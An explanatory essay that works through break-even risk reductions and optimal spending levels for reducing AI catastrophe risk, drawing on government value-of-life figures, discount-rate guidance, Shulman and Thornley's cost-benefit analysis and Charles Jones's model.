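# Break-even probabilities for AI risk reduction, with and without counting future generations

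## What a break-even probability is and how it depends on whose lives count

A break-even probability is the smallest reduction in a disaster's probability that would justify the cost of achieving it. For AI, the disaster is one in which advanced systems kill most of humanity or permanently take control of its future. The cost is mostly money spent on research into making such systems safe and on testing and regulating them. No such disaster has happened, so there is no track record for estimating the risk, and expert estimates are guesses informed by trends and argument. A break-even calculation does not reduce that uncertainty, but it replaces the general question of what AI safety is worth with a narrower one, such as whether $10 billion would plausibly lower the chance of catastrophe by a particular amount.

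The reduction in risk needed to break even depends heavily on whose lives count. If every person who might ever live counts as much as anyone alive now, an AI catastrophe would destroy so much that even a tiny reduction in its probability would be worth almost any cost. If only people alive today count, the reduction has to be far larger, and it is not obvious that a given programme would achieve it.

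Governments already use break-even analysis for other dangers. The US Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010) treats it as a variant of cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of a measure's benefits with its costs. Break-even analysis finds the threshold at which the two are equal. In the lexicon's example, a security policy would pay for itself only if it made an attack at least a hundred times less likely. The analysts judged that improbable and rejected the policy. They only had to be confident that its effect would be smaller than that, so they did not need a precise estimate.

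### The formula

An article in Slate on security spending starts with the example of a dangerous curve in a road. An analyst calculates the yearly benefit of a safety measure, such as a warning sign, by multiplying the yearly probability of an accident, the loss an accident causes, and the fraction by which the measure reduces the probability or the loss. If, for illustration, the chance of an accident is 10% a year, an accident costs $1 million, and the sign halves the chance, then the sign is worth buying if it costs less than $50,000 a year.

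The AI case has the same structure. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe without a programme and p₁ the probability with it. Let V be the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and C the cost of the programme. The expected benefit is (p₀ − p₁) × V, and the programme breaks even when

(p₀ − p₁) × V = C, which is to say p₀ − p₁ = C / V.

The break-even reduction is the cost, C, divided by the value at stake, V. C covers everything people give up for the programme, which may include more than its budget. V is the difference in value between a world without the catastrophe and a world with it. It depends on how many people die, how many more years each would have lived, and whether people who would have been born later are counted. C and V have to be in the same unit, so the calculation needs an exchange rate between money and years of life. Much of the disagreement about AI spending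 is about V or that exchange rate.

The break-even reduction does not depend on p₀, the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% can therefore agree on the break-even reduction, though they will probably disagree about how hard it is to achieve.

### A $10 billion example

The worked example below uses public figures and a hypothetical programme that costs $10 billion. It is not anyone's published estimate.

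The $10 billion could instead fund health charities. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, has set its bar for health grants at saving a year of healthy life for $100. *Our Top Charities* (2025), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the average cost of saving a life through its recommended programmes at $3,500 to $5,500, and most of the people saved are young children. If such a child lives about 55 more years, which is life expectancy at birth in Nigeria according to Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026*, the price is roughly $65 to $100 per life-year, close to Coefficient Giving's bar. At $100 each, $10 billion buys 100 million life-years, provided the charities could absorb that much money without the price rising.

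The value at stake for people alive today is the number of people multiplied by the years each has left. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses 40 remaining years per person, which is global life expectancy of roughly 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded. Together these give about 330 billion (3.3 × 10¹¹) life-years.

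Dividing 100 million by 330 billion gives about 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points (pp). A fall in probability from 5% to 4% is one percentage point. To break even, the programme needs about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

Numbers this small are hard to grasp intuitively. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining an enormous set of worlds that differ only in what we are uncertain about, with each possibility appearing as often as the evidence warrants. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points then means that the measures prevent a catastrophe in one world out of every thousand. The $10 billion programme would need to prevent one in three worlds out of every ten thousand. In all the other worlds, the money makes no difference, either because no catastrophe would have happened without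 it or because one happens despite it.

Other reasonable inputs shift the answer, though not by much:

- Before Coefficient Giving changed its name and lowered its bar, Open Philanthropy demanded about twice as much good per dollar, which works out at $50 per life-year. At that price the break-even doubles to 0.06 pp.
- If the catastrophe kills 5 billion people and not everyone, the break-even is 0.05 pp.
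- *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an online essay, uses a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves 32.5 years per person and a break-even a little under 0.04 pp.
- If the catastrophe would come ten years from now, most people alive today will have lived through those ten years anyway. They then have about 30 years each to lose, and the break-even is again about 0.04 pp.

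All of these stay within a factor of about two of the original figure, but changing the moral assumptions can change it by a factor of millions.

### Absolute and relative reductions

"This would cut the risk by 1%" can describe a relative or an absolute reduction. The essay on person-affecting value assumes a project that costs $1 billion a year and reduces extinction risk over the century by 1%, from 1% to 0.99%. The relative reduction, the share of the existing risk that the project removes, is 1%, while the absolute reduction is 0.01 percentage points. Entering 1 percentage point into the formula by mistake would overstate the benefit a hundredfold.

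The confusion can also make a measure look weaker than it is. Shulman and Thornley discuss a cut of 0.2 percentage points in the yearly risk of a pandemic as damaging as COVID-19. Such pandemics have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%, and the measure would have to remove a fifth of it.

The break-even reduction is always an absolute one. To judge whether a programme could achieve it, one has to compare it with the baseline risk, meaning the risk as it stands with existing safeguards in place. For the $10 billion example:

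| Baseline risk of catastrophe | Risk after a cut of 0.03 pp | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 30% |
| 1% | 0.97% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.97% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9.97% | 0.3% |

The lower rows are closer to what many people who study the subject believe. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. If the risk is that large, $10 billion of spending breaks even by removing well under a hundredth of it. If the risk is one in a thousand, the spending has to remove nearly a third of it, which would be hard for any programme to achieve.

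Homeland security analysts often instead fix the share of the risk that a policy would remove and solve for the baseline probability at which its benefits equal its costs. If the $10 billion programme removed 1% of whatever risk there is, it would break even at a baseline of about 3%, because 1% of 3% is the 0.03 pp reduction it needs. Both the baseline risk and the reduction are called break-even probabilities, so it matters which one an author means.

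### Whose lives count

The example above is a present-person count, which includes only benefits to people alive today. The closest moral theory is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills billions of people, but preventing later generations from being born is no further loss, since nobody is there to suffer it.

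It matters whether a person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or also those who will exist regardless of what we do. Suppose someone plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer, an example from the essay on person-affecting value. If only people who exist now count, there is nothing wrong with the bomb, but if people who will exist regardless also count, there is, because some of them will be around when it goes off. Counting only people who exist now also makes the timing of a risk important, because the later a catastrophe comes, the fewer of them will be left for it to kill.

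The total view holds that adding a happy life makes the world better in proportion to that life's welfare. Creating someone who will have fifty happy years is then as good as giving fifty more happy years to someone who already exists. If the future could hold a million times as many life-years as present people have left, counting them all makes V about a million times larger and the break-even reduction about a million times smaller.

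Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority; strong longtermism holds that it is the overriding one. The best-known argument for giving extinction so much weight, as Shulman and Thornley present it, combines the total view's central claim with the claims that the expected number of future people is enormous and that their lives will be good on average. Not every longtermist accepts all of this, and some care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that followed the argument would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which most citizens would not accept.

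Someone who holds the total view can still use the present-person count as a lower bound on a programme's value. If the programme is worth its cost when only present lives are counted, adding future lives that are expected to be good strengthens the case.

The moral views also differ over which catastrophes matter most. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophe need not be existential. Ord estimates the probability of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%, because humanity would very probably recover, even if that took millennia. If only people alive today count, a war that kills 6 billion of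 them causes most of the loss that extinction would. On the total view, it is a far smaller loss than extinction, provided the survivors rebuild. AI could also cause an existential catastrophe that is not a global one, if humans permanently lost control but nobody died. A count of deaths among people alive today would not include that loss.

### Donors and governments

Two decision-makers who count the same people can have different break-even probabilities if they put different prices on a year of life. The $100 in the example is a donor's price, which reflects what else the money could buy rather than how much a year of life is worth. Open Philanthropy valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, in units of a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, but would not pay more than about $50 for one because other grants could supply it at that price.

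A government doing cost-benefit analysis asks whether its citizens value a benefit at more than it costs them. It usually uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate for preventing one expected death from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk. Values per year of life are on a similar scale. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the $50,000 threshold American health analysts often cite would be more than $100,000 after adjusting for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s. At $100,000 per life-year, the break-even for the $10 billion programme falls a thousandfold to 0.00003 pp, still counting all 8.2 billion people. Governments generally give most weight to their own citizens. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, Americans would lose about 14.6 billion life-years if all of them died in a catastrophe within the next decade. Counting only those life-years puts the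 break-even at about 0.0007 pp, which is still about one-fortieth of the break-even for a donor who counts the whole world.

So a programme can be good value for a government but a poor choice for a philanthropist. The essay on person-affecting value comes to roughly this conclusion about reducing extinction risk in general. Its mean estimate is $9,200 per life-year, which is less than rich countries pay for an extra life-year through health care but more than the best global health charities pay.

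Shulman and Thornley think that much more government spending on catastrophic risks would be justified "even if future generations do not matter at all". *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is worth it in most of the scenarios he considers, with no value placed on the welfare of future generations. Whether present lives alone can justify spending by donors is much less settled. The estimate of $9,200 per life-year assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century. If the risk is instead Ord's 10% for AI alone, and $1 billion a year still removes a hundredth of it, the cost drops to around $900 per life-year, which is still about nine times what Coefficient Giving will pay. To meet Coefficient Giving's threshold on present lives alone, the same money would have to remove nearly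 a tenth of the risk.

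## Counting only people alive today by the standard government method

Shulman and Thornley base their conclusion about government spending on the cost-benefit method that US agencies use to judge highway barriers and pollution limits. The method requires a dollar value for preventing a death and a rate for discounting later benefits. Shulman and Thornley use values of life from 2021, and the US government has since revised its guidance on both the value and the rate, so their result needs updating.

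### The price of a small risk

Agencies ask what people would pay for slightly better odds of survival, not what someone would pay to escape certain death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an explanatory page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The value of a statistical life (VSL) in that group is therefore $10 million.

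The evidence comes from wages, purchases and surveys. Wage studies compare jobs that differ in danger but are otherwise alike. If the riskier job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,400 a year more, the workers who take it are accepting $14 million per expected death. Economists can make the same calculation from what people spend on smoke alarms, airbags and bicycle helmets. In surveys, they ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies and European ones on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley. Both methods have weaknesses, since workers may misjudge how dangerous a job is and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. But there is a lot of evidence. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, cite a 2025 review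 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compares 277 studies covering 49 countries.

The government's 2003 guidance mentions studies with values from $1 million to $10 million and lets agencies choose their own figure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The agencies' central figures have nonetheless ended up close together. The current version of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $11.8 million for 2021. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) puts the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) figure at $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

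Most of the rise reflects inflation and higher incomes rather than new research on risk. HHS started from a literature review with a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013 and has raised that figure by about 55% since. It also assumes people will pay more for safety as they get richer, so its central value rises about 1.1% a year after inflation, reaching $15.6 million in 2035.

### Which discount rate applies

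Governments discount later benefits mainly because money they spend now could have earned a return elsewhere. A benefit ten years away is worth about half as much as the same benefit today at a discount rate of 7% a year, and about three-quarters as much at 3%.

In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the rules for these analyses, lowered the discount rate for regulations to 2%, as Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* reports. A 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, directed OMB to bring back the 2003 version of the rules. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB did so in February 2025. Agencies that write regulations now use both 3% and 7%.

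A research budget falls under a different document, Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes. In 2025 the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revoked the 2023 version and restored the 1992 one (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The 1992 version, *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (OMB, 1992), sets a base discount rate of 7% after inflation, roughly the average pre-tax return on private investment at the time. Analysts must also show how the result changes at other rates.

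Current guidance also includes much lower rates that would be easy to use by mistake. Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, lists inflation-adjusted Treasury rates of 1.1% to 2.0% for questions such as whether an agency should lease or buy something. The memo rules them out for regulations and public investment. Shulman and Thornley present discounting at 7% as the cautious choice, but it is now the standard rate for a federal programme.

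### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

The calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. If the risk is the same in each decade, that is about 1.85% per decade.

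Shulman and Thornley expect the world population to stay under 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of the population. If everyone is equally exposed, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. About 6% of Americans will die of other causes during the decade, which lowers the average risk to about 1%. This is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

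The 1% figure is rough because Shulman and Thornley count all of Ord's 10% estimate for AI as mass death, though it includes outcomes in which humans lose control but nobody dies. This error does not affect the break-even reduction, which does not depend on the baseline.

Their programme is a package of measures against all three dangers. They put the cost over ten years at $319.6 billion and round it up to $400 billion:

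- about $176 billion for the biological security measures in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten
- about $122 billion for a network that would monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens
- less than $1 billion for enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention
- up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk
- up to $10 billion for AI safety research and governance

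They judge that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Assuming that estimate is correct, the remaining steps are simple arithmetic.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 pp × 5/9 | 0.055 pp |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the cut came this year | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
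| Value if it comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | 80% × $646 billion | $517 billion |

Several of these inputs make the package look less worthwhile. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The calculation also puts all the government's costs on the first day and the benefits at the end of the decade. The last line counts only people already alive in 2025. Shulman and Thornley estimate that if a catastrophe struck in 2035, those people would account for about 80% of the American years of life lost, and children born in between would account for the rest. Even the $517 billion is more than the package costs.

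With the inputs they consider more reasonable (a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3%, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points), the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. Most of the improvement comes from the larger risk reduction, which multiplies the benefit by five. The higher VSL multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by about 1.5. Like the smaller estimate, this one includes Americans born during the decade. If 80% of the benefit again goes to people alive today, their share is about 16 times the cost.

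### What the package and the AI money have to achieve

Shulman and Thornley do not state break-even reductions, but their figures imply them. If a 0.1 pp reduction is worth $646 billion, a $400 billion package breaks even at a reduction of 0.1 × 400/646, or about 0.06 pp. Counting only Americans alive today raises the break-even reduction to about 0.08 pp. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of 0.1 pp is somewhat above both figures, so the package passes, but it would fail if the true reduction were half that.

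We can learn little about AI from that result, because about $300 billion of the itemised cost is for preventing pandemics. The AI spending has to be justified separately. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making pandemics like COVID-19 rarer. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly risk of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

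At the same prices, spending $10 billion on AI safety breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 pp, or 0.002 pp if only Americans alive today count. The smaller figure is about a 1-in-65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole package to reduce risk by 0.1 pp. AI safety work would be worth its cost if it delivered just 2% of that reduction, and AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates.

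The government's latest figures lower the break-even probability. With the HHS value for 2035, $15.6 million, and the same 7% discount rate, it is about 0.03 percentage points for the package and 0.0007 percentage points for the AI money. At a 3% rate, both fall by roughly another third. These results slightly overstate the drop, because the cost estimates date from 2021 and 2022 and would also be higher in today's dollars.

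### If a catastrophe could come within a few years

The forecasts behind these numbers assume that dangerous AI is probably decades away. Ord gets his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. In the 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, machine learning researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. By late 2026, many forecasters expected roughly this kind of AI within a few years.

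Preventing a catastrophe is worth more the sooner it would happen, because the benefit is discounted over fewer years. If the danger is three years away, Shulman and Thornley's $1.27 trillion is discounted to $1.04 trillion at 7%, instead of $646 billion. The choice of discount rate also matters less. The table gives the break-even risk reduction for $10 billion of AI spending at their $7 million VSL, counting all Americans.

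| Years until the catastrophe | Break-even at 7% | Break-even at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0010 pp | 0.0009 pp |
| 10 | 0.0015 pp | 0.0011 pp |
| 30 | 0.0060 pp | 0.0019 pp |

The risk reduction needed to break even is about three times as large at a 7% discount rate as at a 3% rate if the catastrophe is thirty years away, but only about an eighth larger if it is three years away.

Almost all the victims of an early catastrophe would also be people alive today, so including children born in the meantime would hardly change the result. Over ten years, new births account for 20% of the years of life at stake. If that share grows evenly, by about 2 percentage points a year, people not yet born would account for only about 6% of the years lost in a catastrophe three years away. The break-even for Americans alive today would then be about 0.001 pp, roughly half the figure for a ten-year wait.

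Short timelines also change the baseline. Ord's 10% risk from AI over a century is only about 1% per decade if spread evenly. Someone who keeps Ord's 20% chance of disaster given human-level AI, but now thinks such AI is nearly certain to arrive this decade, would put the decade's risk close to 20%. A cut of 0.001 pp would then remove about one part in 20,000 of that risk. Ord's 20% may be too low if AI arrives early, because people will probably be better prepared for risks that come later, as Shulman and Thornley point out.

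If a catastrophe comes early, the money has less time to reduce the risk. A government spreading $10 billion evenly over ten years would have spent only $3 billion before a catastrophe in year three. The break-even risk reduction for that $3 billion is lower, about 0.0003 percentage points, but the research it funds would have to produce usable results almost at once.

### Whether the price holds when everyone is at risk

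Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from the choices people make about small, individual risks, such as whether to take a dangerous construction job. If one worker dies, the worker's family, colleagues and country carry on. An AI catastrophe would kill most people together, so the same dollar value may not apply.

The EPA says its regulations typically lower a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 per year. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, which is well within that range, so the size of the reduction is not the problem. The package costs about $1,200 per American. The AI part costs $30 per American, and to break even it has to lower each person's risk of dying ten years from now by slightly less than 1 in 100,000. In the EPA's example, people would pay $100 for a reduction of about that size in the coming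 year.

The deaths are distributed differently from deaths in separate accidents. The 181,500 lives saved are an average over many possible worlds. In 999 of every 1,000, the package prevents no catastrophe, and in the remaining one it saves more than 180 million Americans. When an agency multiplies expected deaths by a VSL, it treats this chance as equal to preventing 181,500 separate fatal accidents. Wage studies cannot show whether people value the two equally, because none of the workers in them faced the end of their society.

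People would probably pay more to avoid the catastrophe than an ordinary VSL implies, though nobody has measured how much more. According to the EPA, studies show that people often pay more for a measure when it protects others as well as themselves. They also pay extra to avoid deaths they particularly dread, such as deaths from cancer, and Shulman and Thornley suggest treating engineered pandemics and nuclear winter similarly. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to survivors. If 5 billion people died, the other 3 or 4 billion would lose relatives, incomes and most of the institutions they depend on.

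Larger reductions raise a more serious difficulty. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to about $2.3 quadrillion. That is far more than the country owns, so it cannot be what Americans would pay to avoid certain death. A VSL is a price for small changes in risk, and the EPA states explicitly that it does not measure what any person or group would pay to prevent a certain death. Someone might pay $100 for a tiny improvement in safety but be unable to pay $10 million for an improvement 100,000 times as large.

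The method works for small risk reductions at modest cost and becomes unreliable as both grow. For a cut of 10 percentage points, a VSL of $7 million implies that a family of four would pay about $1.6 million, which few families could afford. This problem doesn't affect the break-even reductions for the AI spending, because $30 per person is too little to change how much anyone values their remaining income. A programme costing several percent of national income would need a model in which each further dollar is harder to give up.

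Some in government now object to putting a dollar figure on uncertain benefits. Harvard Law School's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped giving money values for the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying that its earlier practice had conveyed "false precision and confidence". Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency still puts dollar figures on uncertain costs, and that omitting them for benefits biases the comparison against regulation. If decades of research on air pollution are not enough to justify a figure, estimates of the risk from AI would certainly fail the same test. A break-even calculation is less exposed to this objection because it does not require an estimate of how much the risk will fall. It still needs a value of life, and someone eventually has to judge whether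 the programme can reach the threshold.

### Lives abroad

The official method also leaves out most of the people who would die. Under Circular A-94, analysts focus on benefits to US citizens and report effects in other countries separately. If a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, reducing its risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, fewer than 4% of them American.

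US practice on counting effects in other countries has varied. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included damage to other countries in its estimate of the harm from carbon emissions, and the 2023 rules for assessing regulations described situations in which agencies could consider global effects. Blomquist, who reviewed a draft of those rules, argued that the main analysis should remain limited to citizens and residents. Counting foreign lives might encourage other countries to sign agreements that benefit Americans, but Blomquist considered that gain uncertain because it depends on negotiation and compliance.

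If all 5 million lives counted at $7 million each, the break-even for $10 billion of AI spending would fall to about 0.00006 pp. An economist might object that the VSL would be lower in poorer countries, where people can pay less for safety. HHS follows the same reasoning when it raises its VSL in line with earnings. If foreign lives counted at only a tenth of the American value, the break-even would be about 0.0004 pp, still less than a third of the domestic figure.

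Governments could also count only the benefits to their own citizens and share the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, it would benefit Americans by $646 billion, so it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

### How low the value of life can go

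This approach predates most of the concern about AI. Shulman and Thornley cite the American judge Richard Posner as a precedent. His 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could end humanity. Posner used a much lower value of life than government agencies do today. The lower the value, the more a programme has to achieve to justify its spending.

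For the $400 billion package, with a 0.1 percentage point risk reduction and 7% discounting, the limit is about $4.3 million per life, which is below every figure in HHS's official range. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the limit drops to about $870,000.

Health economists often put a price on a year of life rather than on a death, and the prices they use are usually lower than a VSL implies. One such price is the $50,000 threshold for American medical treatments, which Shulman and Thornley object has no particular justification. They project that the average American would lose about 44 years of life in a catastrophe, so $50,000 per year works out to $2.2 million per death. The updated figure of $100,000 per year works out to $4.4 million per death.

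HHS itself values a life-year at $611,000, using a 3% discount rate. Part of the gap comes from how the department counts years. A 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years, which discounting reduces to 23.1, and HHS divides its $14.1 million by the smaller number. Dividing by 40.7 instead gives about $346,000, still more than three times the updated medical threshold.

| Value of life used | Break-even for the $400 billion package | Break-even for $10 billion on AI |
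|---|---|---|
| $50,000 per life-year | 0.19 pp | 0.005 pp |
| $100,000 per life-year | 0.10 pp | 0.0024 pp |
| $7 million per death | 0.06 pp | 0.0015 pp |
| $15.6 million per death (HHS for 2035) | 0.03 pp | 0.0007 pp |

All the rows use 7% discounting over ten years and include Americans born before the catastrophe. At $100,000 per life-year, a 0.1 pp reduction in risk is worth $412 billion, just above the package's $400 billion cost. If about 80% of that value goes to people alive today, their share is roughly $330 billion, which is below the cost. The package would then be worthwhile for present Americans alone only if it reduced risk by more than 0.1 pp or cost the itemised $319.6 billion. At $50,000 per life-year, it would need a larger reduction at either cost, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

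Spending on AI risk reduction has a much wider margin. Even at $50,000 per life-year and counting only Americans alive today, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by about 0.006 percentage points, or a 1 in 16,500 chance of preventing one.

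## Finding the right level of spending with Charles Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley's test shows whether a particular package is worth buying, but not whether one half the size, or ten times the size, would be better. Finding the best amount means estimating what each further dollar achieves and stopping when the next one would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

Jones's model calculates the best level of spending, allowing for each further dollar being harder to give up. Counting only people alive today, Jones finds that a 1% risk of extinction would justify spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. But the model effectively counts only one year of that cost. With all ten years counted, the best amount at a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. Many expert estimates are higher than that, so correcting the flaw weakens the case for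 heavy spending but doesn't remove it.

### Covid and the $100,000 figure

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans cut back their activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. Jones observes that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar effort might be reasonable. He gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model, Hall, Jones and Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid altogether.

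The comparison with Covid also weighs a cost against the size of a risk, but a break-even calculation needs the amount by which spending reduces the risk. The lost output did not eliminate the 0.3% risk, since 1.3 million Americans died anyway. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* adds that Covid caused clearly identifiable deaths and the cost of fighting it was well defined, while both the danger from AI and the spending that would reduce it are more speculative.

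Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or close to 6% of GDP per person. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

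Spending 5% of GDP for twenty years costs $85,000 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If the risk is 1% to begin with, the programme has to remove 85% of it to break even.

### The model

A single person, whom economists call a representative agent, stands for the whole population. Over a period of T years, this person divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. At the end of the period there is one chance of extinction, with probability δ(x). If it does not happen, the person goes on to enjoy a future worth V, which the factor β discounts to the present. The person chooses x to maximise

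u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the welfare that consumption brings. Jones takes it as given that AI will be developed, whereas his 2024 paper had asked how much extinction risk faster growth would be worth. The best level of spending satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the welfare lost by giving up one more unit of consumption. The right side is how much spending that unit lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of surviving. As long as the right side is larger, the person should spend more.

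Jones assumes that spending works less and less well as it grows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it. N people each spend x, and α sets how fast the removable risk shrinks as total spending rises. Because α is hard to interpret, Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country devoted one full year's GDP to the problem, using αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

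| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| V/u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | Years until the risk is realised | 10 | 5 to 20 |
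| β | Discount factor, 1% a year | 0.99^T | varies with T |
| θ | How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 2 | fixed |

The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption in 2023. With θ at 2, marginal utility u′(c) equals 1/c², so a person who has given up half their consumption minds losing another dollar four times as much as they would have before. Jones writes in slides from August 2025 that, in the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

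### Solving it for a 0.5% risk

You can solve the model with a calculator. For example, you can set the risk at 0.5%, roughly on the scale of Covid, and leave everything else at its baseline value.

1. **The value of surviving.** A 40-year-old with 40 years to live has 30 left when the danger arrives ten years later, so Jones scales the value of life down from 180 years of consumption to 135. Discounting at 1% a year for ten years brings it to about 122.
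2. **The removable risk.** Half of 0.5% is 0.25%.
3. **The effectiveness of spending.** With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, αN is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93.
4. **The return on the first dollar.** Multiplying the three gives 6.93 × 0.0025 × 122 = 2.11. By the model's accounting, the first dollar of spending brings back $2.11, so some spending is worthwhile.

As the share of income spent, s, rises from zero, the return falls and the sacrifice grows. The best share is the one at which they are equal:

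2.11 × e^(−6.93s) = 1/(1 − s)².

Taking logarithms of both sides gives 0.75 − 6.93s = −2 × ln(1 − s). For small s, the right side is close to 2s, so s is about 0.75/8.93, or 8.4%. Trying nearby values in the original equation gives 8.3%, which is Jones's figure and makes both sides about 1.19.

Jones also offers a quicker approximation, in which the best share is the willingness to pay minus 1/(ξT). Willingness to pay is the value of removing all the removable risk, here about 30% of a year's GDP. Subtracting 1/(ξT), which is 20%, leaves about 10%. The approximation is less accurate for larger risks. At the 1% baseline it gives 40%, while the full equation gives 15.8%.

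### Jones's results

Starting from the baseline, Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
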